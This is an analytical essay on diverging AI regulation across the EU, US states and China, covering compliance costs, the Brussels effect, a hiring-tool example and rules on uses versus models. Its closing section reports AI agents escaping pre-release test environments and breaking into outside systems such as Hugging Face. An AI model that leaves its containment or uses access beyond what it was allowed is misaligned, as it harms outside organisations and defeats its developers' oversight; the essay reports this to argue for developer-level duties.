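A single rule-maker is a tempting target for regulatory capture, because one successful lobbying campaign can shape the rules for the whole market. ICLE's *Beyond a Moratorium* describes the AI industry's response to the spread of state bills as a "desperate plea for federal preemption", which would leave companies with one legislature to persuade. But Lancieri and colleagues warn that companies can also play governments off against each other until all of them weaken their rules. In their account, American technology companies used the fear of losing the AI race to obtain the veto of SB 1047 in California, and European companies used it to soften the AI Act.

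Which danger is greater depends on whether a company can avoid a strict law by moving. Moving mostly doesn't get a company out of the AI Act, which applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU. Copyright may be an exception. The Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether that law covers training done outside the EU, so developers have a reason to train there.

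### How American states copied one another

American states have started to share rules without any federal law. After California passed SB 53, New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match, and the governor of Illinois signed a similar law on 6 July 2026. All three laws set the same thresholds for computation and revenue and define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. But only Illinois requires annual independent audits, which start in 2028, and New York's law has no protection for whistleblowers. Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its own only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

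States have copied each other's rules on AI companions too. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 14 new laws on companion chatbots by 1 July, most of them built on earlier ones from California and New York. Eight came from states under full Republican control and six from states under full Democratic control. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), every such law it examined requires reminders that the user is talking to AI and a plan for responding to users who mention suicide. Colorado requires a reminder every three hours for all users, while California requires one every three hours only for minors and Washington requires one every hour for minors.

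GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) goes further and argues that the three frontier laws are moving the United States towards something like the EU's AI Act. Goodwin (2026) disagrees because the American rules don't amount to a comprehensive law. Goodwin has the better case, since the state laws resemble the Act's duties for the most powerful models but have no counterpart to its high-risk tier. Babwah Brennen reports that broad state protections against algorithmic discrimination, the closest American parallel to that tier, have almost collapsed.

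The convergence shows that legislatures can arrive at a common rule by imitation, without a treaty or a central lawmaker, but not that the rule is a good one. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that California's law took effect in January 2026, and Illinois legislators passed theirs within six months. New York's law wasn't yet in force, so Illinois had hardly any results to learn from.

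The states did not act independently either. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, urges states to pass laws that mirror one another, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism". A Politico article that the advocacy group Encode reposted describes his state-by-state campaign as a backup plan after the industry's efforts in Congress stalled. OpenAI supports the audits in Illinois, so the campaign isn't simply a push for weaker rules. But it shows that a company can work for a uniform rule in many legislatures at once, which weakens the argument that having many rule-makers protects against regulatory capture.

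American states also share a language, a constitution and a national market. Their example says little about whether Beijing would copy Sacramento.

### The Brussels effect

The EU may be able to spread its rules without anyone's agreement. Bradford's term "Brussels effect" describes how companies adopt the EU's strict rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to run than two. Brookings cites websites that ask visitors everywhere for consent to cookies. In a legal version of the effect, other legislatures copy the EU's law.

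For companies to behave this way, the EU needs a large market and the capacity to enforce its rules. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation* adds that the rules must be strict enough to satisfy other jurisdictions, that demand must not depend much on regulation, and that the product must be hard to split into separate versions. Crum doubts that AI applications meet the last condition, since companies can easily vary them by country. A recruiter's chatbot can have different settings in Lyon and Dallas, but training two versions of the underlying model costs far more. The EU's duties on developers will therefore probably spread further abroad than its duties on uses, though neither will make a chatbot acceptable to Chinese censors.

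The main evidence for the Brussels effect comes from a Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of 2,973 companies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that 13% of them had a formal framework for governing AI. Of those, 53% cited the AI Act, and 47% of the companies that cited it had headquarters outside the EU, which is roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. Many of them sell in the EU and may simply be obeying a law that binds them, which Greenleaf's *EU AI Act* distinguishes from other kinds of Brussels effect. A company can also cite the law without changing its products to comply with it.

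Other evidence shows companies treating Europe as a separate market. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across the EU and the UK mainly to regulation, above all data protection, but finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. Delays have become rarer, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026.

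Few legislatures have copied the EU's AI Act. The think tank CEPA found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, neither of which had become law, and that Peru had laws that echo the EU's. South Korea's AI Basic Act borrows the EU's language on risk and transparency but requires no outside audit and caps fines at about €21,000. Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom chose lighter approaches.

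People who want national rules to differ have reason to welcome a weak Brussels effect, because a strong one would spread the EU's mistakes to countries that had no vote on them. The Center for Data Innovation (2026) argues that EU digital rules already impose significant costs on poorer countries, and that these countries would do better to write flexible rules for their own conditions.

### Who measures the results

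The harmonisers' best reply is that people can learn from differing rules only if someone compares their effects, and that companies have to pay for the differences in the meantime. Even "experimentalist governance", the theory that Crum prefers to the Brussels effect, depends on comparison. Under it, governments keep their own rules but monitor one another's results and copy what works.

There is little to compare yet, because neither Colorado's 2024 law nor the EU's high-risk tier has produced results. The AI Act contains provisions for regulatory learning, but Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* that these operate within a complex network. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) discusses the EU's open-data policies as a way to speed up this learning.

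GovAI's study makes a useful comparison between the EU and the UK, which have broadly similar data-protection laws. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU, but only 7% in the UK. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. That suggests the EU could reduce delays by giving guidance sooner, without changing the law. The comparison is also a reason for caution about harmonisation, because similar laws had different effects.

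GovAI could make this comparison because companies announce when and where they release models. Finding out whether bias audits make hiring fairer would be much harder, since researchers would need comparable data on applicants from places with and without the audits. Governments that want to learn from one another's rules would therefore still have to agree on what companies should record and what counts as an incident.

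## What differing rules cost developers

A company that sells a hiring chatbot only in France has to comply with the EU's AI Act, and this cost of regulation would remain even if every other country copied the Act word for word. If the company also sells the chatbot in the United States and China, the further work it has to do to meet each country's different rules is an additional cost. Harmonisation can remove only this additional cost, but most published estimates measure the cost of regulation as a whole.

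### A formula for the extra cost

Suppose that compliance costs an amount F in each jurisdiction, that the company sells in n jurisdictions, and that it can reuse a share s of its work in every jurisdiction after its first. Then:

total = F + (n − 1)(1 − s)F

Under identical rules the company would pay F. Everything after the plus sign is the cost of the differences. With three jurisdictions and an F of €100,000, the results are:

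| Reusable share (s) | Total cost | Cost of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| 0.5 | €200,000 | €100,000 |
| 0.9 | €120,000 | €20,000 |

If none of the compliance work is reusable, identical rules would save the company €200,000, while halving the cost of compliance everywhere would save €150,000. If 90% is reusable, identical rules would save only €20,000, and halving the cost would save €60,000. Anyone who wants to help developers therefore needs to know roughly how much of the work is reusable before choosing between common rules and simpler ones.

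Small differences still add up across many jurisdictions. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, and CNTR, a research centre at Brown University, used computational methods to compare 1,804 state and federal bills and found that legislators often borrow one another's wording and then refine it (ACLU and CNTR, 2026). If all fifty states passed laws similar enough for the company to reuse 98% of its work, it would still pay almost twice F.

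The formula treats all jurisdictions as equally demanding, but they aren't. A developer that has prepared a hiring tool for the EU has little left to do for Colorado, while one that starts with Colorado still has most of the EU work to do. A more exact formula would add up what each new market requires beyond the work already done.

Some of the largest costs don't appear in the formula. If one country requires what another forbids, a company has to build two versions of its product or leave a market. Delays reduce sales, and legal uncertainty makes companies pay for advice or hold back features that may well be lawful. If a company leaves China, n falls from three to two, so the formula gives a lower cost even though the company has lost a market.

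### A hiring tool in three markets

An American developer whose chatbot ranks job applicants might want to sell it to employers in New York City, Colorado, Lyon and Shanghai. Bowen and Lölfing's *Patchwork vs Framework* compares EU and American law and uses a hiring tool as one of its examples. The table below extends the comparison to China and to Colorado's new law. Ordinary anti-discrimination law applies in addition to the duties in the table.

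| | European Union (from 2 December 2027) | United States | China | Reusable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hiring is on the high-risk list | Colorado (from 1 January 2027): the tool materially influences a hiring decision. New York City: an employer uses an automated hiring tool | Personal-data law covers automated decisions about people. AI filing rules apply if the service is open to the public and could influence opinion | No |
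| Documents | Technical file, risk-management records, instructions for employers | Colorado: purpose, kinds of training data, known failures | Assessment of the effects on personal data; for public generative services, proof of lawful training data | Mostly, in different formats |
| Tests | Accuracy, robustness, security and bias, followed by the provider's own conformity assessment | New York City: a yearly independent bias audit | Security assessment, where the filing rules apply | Partly |
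| Filings | Entry in the EU database, declaration of conformity, CE mark | No state approval or filing before sale; New York City employers publish a summary of the audit | Algorithm filing, where the rules apply | No |
| Local presence | An authorised representative in the EU | None under these AI laws | A China-based entity to make the filing | No |
| Duties to applicants | Notice, and an explanation on request | Notice; in Colorado, an explanation within 30 days of a rejection and a chance of human review | An explanation, and a right to refuse purely automated decisions | Mostly |

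Bowen and Lölfing conclude that "classifications do not travel", so a developer has to work out separately in each market whether the law covers its tool. They also conclude that a single compliance process can't satisfy both the EU and the American states. The EU requires compliance work to be finished before the tool goes on sale, while the states mostly act afterwards.

Bowen and Lölfing also found savings. Companies can base much of their work on two voluntary frameworks, one from the American standards agency NIST and the other an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, because both match the AI Act's requirements fairly well. One carefully planned impact assessment can serve both the EU and the United States, and one incident-handling procedure can trigger reports to several regulators. Developers still have to complete the EU's conformity assessment, CE marking and formal documentation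 separately. Bowen and Lölfing work for law firms that advise on such matters, which gives them some incentive to present compliance as complicated, but the overlaps they list make it look simpler.

Most of the duties in the table add to one another, and few conflict. For example, the EU requires developers to test for unequal results. Doing so breaks no rule in Texas, where unequal results alone don't prove a violation of the ban on intentional discrimination.

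Data about applicants is harder to reuse. New York's auditors compare how a tool treats people of different races and sexes. EU data-protection law restricts the use of data on racial origin, and the AI Act allows its use to find and correct bias only under strict conditions. American racial categories would also make little sense for applicants in Lyon or Shanghai. The developer can reuse its testing software, but it needs new test data and will get new results.

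A developer also cannot count on keeping all its applicants' records in one place. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) gives the example of Uber, which the Dutch data-protection authority fined €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without sufficient safeguards. The United States limits the transfer of sensitive data to countries it regards as a security concern. Companies respond by storing data separately in each region, and each store needs its own compliance work.

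### China's local filer and local data

Only an entity based in China can file an algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to MoFo Tech's *AI Trends For 2026*, a note from a law firm. A foreign developer therefore needs a Chinese subsidiary or a partner willing to file for it. The EU's demand for an authorised representative is much lighter, because the representative mainly keeps documents and answers regulators, and the developer can keep running the service from abroad.

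MoFo Tech also reports strict requirements to store data inside China, though how strictly they apply depends on the amount and sensitivity of a company's data. A hiring tool collects names, work histories and often identity numbers, so its developer would probably have to host the Chinese service in China and plan for any data exports. Although Chinese law doesn't expressly prohibit foreign AI services, the filing, storage and content rules together make them so hard to offer to the public that MoFo Tech suggests building a separate Chinese version alongside the "global" one.

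If the developer replaces the underlying model with a Chinese one, it has to repeat its tests for accuracy and bias, because it ran the earlier ones on a different system. For testing, s then falls close to zero.

Some of these duties may not apply to a hiring tool. MoFo Tech notes that foreign companies often sell to businesses instead of the public, so fewer rules apply to them. There is a good case that a tool that only ranks CVs for an employer's staff falls outside the filing rules. The case is weaker if the tool also chats with applicants, who are members of the public. The personal-data law applies either way.

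### The 2021 study and the €31 billion claim

The most detailed cost estimate is also one of the oldest. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, calculated for the European Commission what the planned AI Act would cost. They listed the tasks that each requirement would create and estimated the hours for each from standard tables developed by Germany's statistical office. They then checked the results with experts and companies in workshops. For an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop, they arrived at these yearly figures:

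| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17% of the development cost. Renda and colleagues expected the total to be roughly 36% lower by 2025, because companies already do some of this work and learn to do the rest faster. A company without a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling its work, would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to create one and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

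These figures measure the cost of one law and don't include an estimate of s, but they allow a rough guess. If the developer can reuse its work on oversight and robustness in the United States but has to redo the rest, s is 0.63 and the American market adds about €10,800. If it also enters China with a different model and can reuse only the work on oversight, China adds about €21,500, bringing the total for all three markets to about €61,600, or 2.1 times F. The American figure is probably too high, because the requirements there are lighter than the EU's. The total may be too low, because Renda and colleagues left out outside legal advice, which a company has to buy again in each jurisdiction.

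The quality management system is the largest cost item in the study but adds little to the cost of differing rules. A company can use one system for several products and, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers many of the same controls, can reuse much of that system in several countries.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) in Washington, published a much larger estimate of €31 billion. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also put the cost to a small company with one high-risk product at up to €400,000. In CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), researchers behind the Commission's study objected that Mueller had misapplied their figures. The €31 billion seemed to come from applying the 17% to all spending on AI, although they had assumed that only about 10% of systems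 would be high-risk. The €400,000 seemed to be the cost of setting up a quality management system and maintaining it for a year, but companies that already have such a system don't pay the full amount.

ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) records the dispute over that last item. Mueller wanted to count the system because it is expensive, while Commission staff thought this would mislead because most companies that make AI already had one. That may be true of a medical device manufacturer, but it is doubtful for a start-up with a hiring chatbot. CEPS was clearly right about the €31 billion, but the figure still appears in the headline of a 2026 industry article, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*.

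### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In another ITIF report, *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, published in September 2026, Nagrath (2026) argues that American companies bear most of the Act's burden because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. She cites market shares and possible fines but doesn't estimate compliance costs. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, which for Microsoft would be nearly $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year she gives for its AI business. But only companies that break the law can be fined, and the 7% limit applies only to prohibited practices. The limit for most other violations is 3%.

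Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, estimate a loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030, which they present as the "patchwork's economic toll". They used an economic model to apply Colorado's 2024 law to the whole country and added a projection that such a law would reduce productivity by 1%. Because this gives every state the same law, the figures estimate the cost of one strict, uniform law rather than the cost of a patchwork.

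Crenshaw and Richards also say that a business operating nationwide must in effect follow the most restrictive state law. To the extent this is true, the business complies once, with the strictest law, and the differences between states cost it little. Its complaint is then about strictness, which a uniform law as strict as Colorado's would not resolve.

ACT | The App Association commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 small technology firms. Among those that develop AI, 58% in the EU and the UK and 44% in the United States said regulation had delayed their launches. The 14-point gap is a better guide to the effect of Europe's stricter rules than the 58% alone, although firms may be wrong about what caused their delays.

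ACT also estimates that the average European firm loses €94,000 to €322,000 a year, but most of that comes from a faulty calculation. It multiplies a typical firm's operating expenses of $1.75 million by the length of the delay and four percentages: the 85% of firms that save money with AI, the 60% that face delays, the 50% of savings that ACT assumes depend on the delayed models, and the 70% of losses that it assumes firms can't avoid. This gives $78,000 for a three-month delay and $313,000 for a year. But ACT leaves out the share of costs that AI saves, which was a median of 8.9% in its own survey. Including it reduces the losses to about $7,000 and $28,000.

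The survey that comes closest to measuring differences between rules covers only Europe. DutchBasecamp, an organisation for start-ups, questioned 155 founders between February and June 2026. According to CCIA's *79% of Tech Founders Hit by Regulatory Friction* (2026), 58% had delayed entering another EU country within the past year, and more than half had avoided a country because of regulatory concerns. The questions covered all digital law, and founders with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages don't represent European start-ups in general. The answers still pose a problem for supporters of harmonisation, because EU countries already share most of these laws, and the founders' difficulties came partly from how national authorities interpret and enforce the same text.

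CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025) estimated that all EU digital rules together cost American companies up to $97.6 billion a year, of which compliance made up $2.2 billion.

Delayed launches are easier to observe than lost revenue. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Meta's chatbots reached the EU 18 months after they reached the United States, and Google's AI Overviews nine months later. In GovAI's data, Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, compared with an average of 11%. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more obstacles than text models. Europeans rarely had to wait for the best model available, though the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then ranked first, arrived 71 days late.

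A later launch in Europe shows that European rules were harder to satisfy than American ones, but not how much common rules would save developers. If the United States had adopted the EU's data-protection law, Americans might have waited too. Common AI rules would also leave many of these delays in place. GovAI traced most of them to data protection, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms when it held back its AI features.

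| Estimate | Who paid for or published it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Renda and colleagues | The European Commission | Cost of one planned law |
| Mueller; Nagrath | ITIF and its affiliate; technology companies are among ITIF's funders | Cost of one law; exposure to its fines |
| Crenshaw and Richards | The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby | Cost of one law applied nationwide |
| ACT | ACT, a trade group that Apple helps to fund | Effects of regulation; some comparison between regions |
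| CCIA, 2025 | CCIA, a trade group for technology companies | Cost of all EU digital law |
| CCIA, 2026 | DutchBasecamp, launched with CCIA; the announcement names no funder | Regulation in general, partly differences between EU countries |
| GovAI | GovAI, a non-profit research organisation | Delays from stricter rules, mainly on data |

No econometric study appears to have isolated the cost of differing AI rules. Even estimates of what a single law costs are weak. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls them "notoriously unreliable" and instead experiments with asking chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. Differing rules impose some cost on developers, but nobody has shown whether it is a tenth of their compliance spending or most of it.

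### Large firms and small ones

A fixed cost matters less to a company with more revenue. The typical small firm in ACT's survey takes in $2.15 million a year, so a new quality management system at the Commission study's prices would cost it 10% to 18% of a year's revenue. The same system would cost Microsoft about 0.0001% of its $281.7 billion revenue for the 2025 financial year. The Fortune opinion piece *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) gives the example of a three-person company with a hiring tool, which in many places has the same basic duties as a company with a thousand employees.

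Legislators can reduce this burden without making any rules uniform. The European Commission estimated that simpler documentation would save smaller companies at least €225 million a year (Eunews, 2025). The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the savings estimates behind the EU's reform package as simplistic and one-sided because they leave out negative effects that could outweigh the savings. Still, simpler documentation would almost certainly save small companies something, because it removes work they would otherwise do.

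Small companies can also avoid the cost of differing rules by selling only in their home market. A start-up that sells only in France pays nothing for American or Chinese compliance, but it loses foreign customers to larger rivals. Because that loss doesn't appear in its accounts, the burden on small firms is easy to underestimate. Large developers can afford the paperwork, but differing rules are more likely to delay their launches in Europe or require them to build a separate version for China.

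### Rules on use differ too

Most of the American patchwork of state AI bills already concerns applications, although supporters of application-focused rules often present them as a cure for it. Truth on the Market's *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?*, a survey of state AI bills published by ICLE, found that about three-quarters target what people do with AI. The rest concern how developers design, train or evaluate models. The published summary omits how many bills ICLE examined and how it classified them, so the exact share deserves some caution.

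Other surveys have similar findings. Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, found that state lawmakers moved in 2025 from sweeping AI frameworks towards narrower, transparency-based rules, and that regulating sensitive uses was one of their main approaches. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that most of the laws passed that year deal with specific harms, and only 26 impose broad duties on private companies. Many bills don't directly concern sellers of AI products. For instance, the University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation 2025* lists 223 bills on how governments use and buy AI, compared with 113 on consumer protection.

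ICLE concluded from its survey that most state AI bills would survive if Congress overrode only state rules on models, so states would keep their power to police fraud and discrimination. But the developer of a hiring tool would still face most of the patchwork of state rules.

ICLE itself warns that rules on use can burden trade between states, and that some of them are in effect rules on models. For example, a law that makes developers liable whenever a customer commits fraud with their model is nominally about fraud, but developers can comply only by changing the model. Differing laws of this kind would place conflicting demands on the most expensive part of a developer's product, which it can least afford to build in several versions.

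States are also dividing applications more finely. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* describes separate bills for health care, mental health and employment, and at least a dozen states considering rules on each of several kinds of system, such as chatbots and pricing algorithms. A company that sells only a hiring tool can ignore most of these bills, but one that sells the same chatbot to recruiters, clinics and landlords may have to comply with three sets of rules in every state, where a horizontal law might have given it one.

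Application-focused rules can still reduce the total cost by lowering F, because they leave low-risk products such as an airline's chatbot almost free of duties. Regulating applications doesn't by itself raise s, because three governments can write incompatible laws on hiring tools as easily as on models. To raise s, governments would also have to agree on something the developer can reuse, such as a common bias test or a technical file that all of them accept.

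## Whether rules on use can prevent the harm

Rules that developers can follow cheaply in three markets have little value if they don't prevent harm. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, object that the media call them all "AI legislation", whether they deal with deepfakes, biased decisions or rogue AI. Different people can prevent each of these harms.

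Some harms, such as a wrong diagnosis, arise in a known use. Others arise when a criminal misuses a product. A few arise before a product exists, or outside any product.

| Harm | Who could have prevented it | At what cost |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic's chatbot mistakes a skin cancer for a harmless rash | The firm that sells the chatbot, by testing it on known cases; the clinic, by having a doctor check; the model's developer, if the fault is in the model | Tests for every product; doctors' time; changes to the model |
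| A criminal imitates a customer's voice and empties a bank account | The bank, by asking for better proof of identity; the voice service, by checking whose voice it copies | Slower banking for everyone; some lost legitimate uses |
| A model under test breaks into another company's systems | The developer, by containing the test; sometimes the other company, through better security | Slower and more expensive tests |

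### Purpose in predictive and generative AI

A rule on use is well suited to preventing wrong diagnoses by a clinic's chatbot, because the firm that sells the chatbot knows what it is for. The difficulty is that this firm usually didn't build the model.

Older, predictive AI posed less of a problem for rules on use. A predictive model learns one task from examples with known answers, such as photographs of skin with confirmed diagnoses. Its developer holds back some of the examples, runs the finished model on them and counts the errors. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, explain that such a test has an obvious target, covers a limited range of inputs and gives different testers the same result. The developer also knows the model's purpose before building it, and often works on it with the customer. A rule on diagnosis therefore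 affects everyone whose work shapes the result.

A generative model, the kind behind chatbots, learns from a general task such as filling in missing words in vast amounts of text. Its developer does most of the work before anyone has chosen a purpose for it. The developer can test general abilities, typically with sets of questions, but a high score on medical questions is a weak guide to how the model will respond to a worried patient who sends a blurred photograph. A customer's instructions and further training can also change the model's behaviour.

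Wang and colleagues still recommend rules on use for generative AI. A story generator, a coding assistant and a hiring tool may run on one model, but they share little except its technical properties, such as the computation behind it, which are a poor guide to the harm each might do. Rules on technique also encourage evasion. When the EU regulated crops altered with recombinant DNA, a form of genetic engineering, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, and the resulting crops may be at least as risky.

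Rules based on an AI system's purpose fit generative AI less well than predictive AI, and so do tests of the model alone. The finished product is easier to test because it has a specific task. For example, the seller of a chatbot that diagnoses rashes can test it on a thousand rashes with known diagnoses. The seller can't foresee everything else that patients will type, but it can limit the chatbot to questions about skin.

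### What the chatbot's seller cannot see

Most firms that build on a leading model use it through an application programming interface (API), which sends each request to the developer's computers and returns the answer. The seller of the clinic's chatbot can see the answers but not the model's weights or training data. If the seller tests the chatbot on published photographs of rashes, it may not know whether those photographs were in the training data. If they were, a good result is little evidence that the chatbot would do well on new ones.

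Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, lists further limits on customers who use a model through an API. They can at most fine-tune it (train it a little further), and can't remove parts of it or design tests around its inner workings. Developers also charge by the amount of data, which discourages the large, routine tests that a medical product needs.

Engler proposed that anyone who sells a model for a high-risk use, such as hiring, medicine or finance, should have to give the buyer the model itself, with documentation on its data and training. The buyer could then test the model without limit inside the finished product. Because the buyer would have all the information, it could also bear all the legal duties, and legislators would not need to define general-purpose AI or divide responsibility along the supply chain. Developers would lose some control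 over their intellectual property and a steady income from access fees, but Engler didn't think these losses justified withholding the model when people's health or jobs were at stake.

The diagnosis of the problem is more convincing than the remedy of transferring model weights. A small medical software firm may lack the computers to run a leading model and the specialists to examine it, so having the weights would not give it the developer's knowledge. Every transfer also creates another copy that could be stolen. Engler conceded that the plan would probably mildly worsen "proliferation harms", the misuse that follows from a model's wide availability. That risk matters more now than it did in November 2022, because models can now hack. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models, so it would be very unlikely to let the company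 send their weights to a French hospital supplier.

A firm that wants full access can already get it by choosing an open-weight model. For closed models, a more practical version of the plan would let the downstream firm or an independent tester run large tests on the developer's computers free of charge, and require the developer to announce changes to the model. The developer would keep the weights, but the firm would learn less than Engler wanted.

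### When a rule on one firm makes the product less safe

Engler's plan would put all the duties on the firm that applies the model. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show that a rule on that firm alone can leave a product less safe than no rule would. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices. In the simplest version, a model maker and a downstream firm build one product:

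1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one firm or both.
2. The firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The model maker raises safety from zero to a level m, at a cost of m².
4. The downstream firm raises it further, to a final level t, at a cost of (t − m)².
5. The product earns revenue equal to t.

Either firm can pull out, and then neither earns anything. If they split the revenue evenly, their profits are:

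maker's profit = t/2 − m²

downstream firm's profit = t/2 − (t − m)²

Without a rule, each firm adds safety until a little more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Each stops after adding 0.25, so the product ends at 0.50. The formulas give these results for different rules:

| Minimum for the maker | Minimum for the finished product, binding the downstream firm | Maker's level (m) | Final safety (t) | Maker's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
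|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Suppose the minimum is 0.49 and binds only the downstream firm. That firm has to reach 0.49 whatever the maker does, so any work the maker does up to 0.24 leaves the final product unchanged. The maker would pay for this work and earn nothing from it, so it does none. The downstream firm does everything and barely makes a profit. In the paper's own calculation, the firms also renegotiate the split once they know the rule, and the product again ends at 0.49.

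A minimum of 0.38 lowers safety more, by almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.30 has no effect, because a product that poor would earn the maker too little. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't reduce safety below the unregulated level unless it is so strict that the firms abandon the product.

Duties on both firms can leave both better off. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so each does less than would be best for the two together. They could promise each other to do more, but the downstream firm moves last and would profit from breaking its promise. A binding rule prevents this. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation. The table also shows that a modest duty on the maker can be enough to stop the damage. A minimum of 0.25, which the maker would have reached anyway, keeps the product at 0.50.

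The result depends on several assumptions. One is that revenue rises with safety, which requires customers to recognise a safer product and be willing to pay for it. Otherwise, neither firm has a commercial reason to invest in safety, and even a weak minimum helps. The economic model also represents safety as a single number, so the downstream firm can always make up for what the maker leaves out. In reality, the downstream firm can't fix some faults, and a maker that ignored them would have no product to sell to a regulated clinic. The economic model includes only one maker, whereas a real clinic's supplier might switch to a rival with a safer AI model. A rule that affects only clinics is also unlikely to make a developer with customers in every industry neglect safety.

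Some of the assumptions are less restrictive than they look. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this shape, some weak minimum backfires whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. They also solved nearly 50,000 versions in which the firms invest in performance as well as safety, and found the same fall when the rule was weak and applied mainly to the downstream firm. But these results come from calculations rather than observations of companies. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer stresses that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

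The paper counts against light duties that bind only deployers, especially because a regulator rarely knows what level of safety companies would have reached without the rule. It doesn't count against medical device approval, which probably requires more safety than the market would.

### Criminals and the obstacles in their way

A criminal who uses AI to imitate a bank customer's voice is already breaking the law, so a special rule against that use adds little beyond a heavier penalty. Prevention mostly depends on others, such as the bank. Wang and colleagues propose tracing the steps that lead to a harm, identifying the obstacles that existing safeguards rely on, and asking which of them AI removes. A bank that accepts a voice as proof of identity, for example, relies on voices being hard to copy. AI has removed that obstacle, but the bank can ask for other proof, which works whichever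 model the criminal used.

Advocates of application-focused rules apply this approach to biological weapons. A person with a harmful idea still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and governments can intervene by screening orders, licensing researchers and securing laboratories. AI may spread knowledge without removing these physical obstacles. If a model did help people get around them, the existing controls would be much less effective, and the developer would be one of the few parties still able to prevent the harm.

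Wang and colleagues accept rules on the technology itself if three conditions are met: rules on use demonstrably can't deal with the risk; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits exceed its harms. One candidate they give is requiring image generators to have built-in filters against sexual images of real people, because these images do harm immediately and are hard to remove. Although the paper recommends rules on use, these conditions leave room for an exception for catastrophic misuse, the danger that supporters of developer-level rules stress most.

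Engler thought that nothing done to a model could prevent malicious use, because people can retrain it. That is true of people who have a downloaded copy and enough skill. But people who use a company's online service have to get past its filter, and even an imperfect filter will stop some of them.

### Models that had no users yet

According to the Institute for Law & AI, in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. One of Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

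These models had no customers or deployers during the tests, and nobody had put them to the use that caused the harm. Hacking laws and compensation claims may still apply afterwards, but a rule that covers a particular use, such as hiring or diagnosis, gives a regulator nothing to check beforehand. Only the developer could have contained the test, and OpenAI had some warning.

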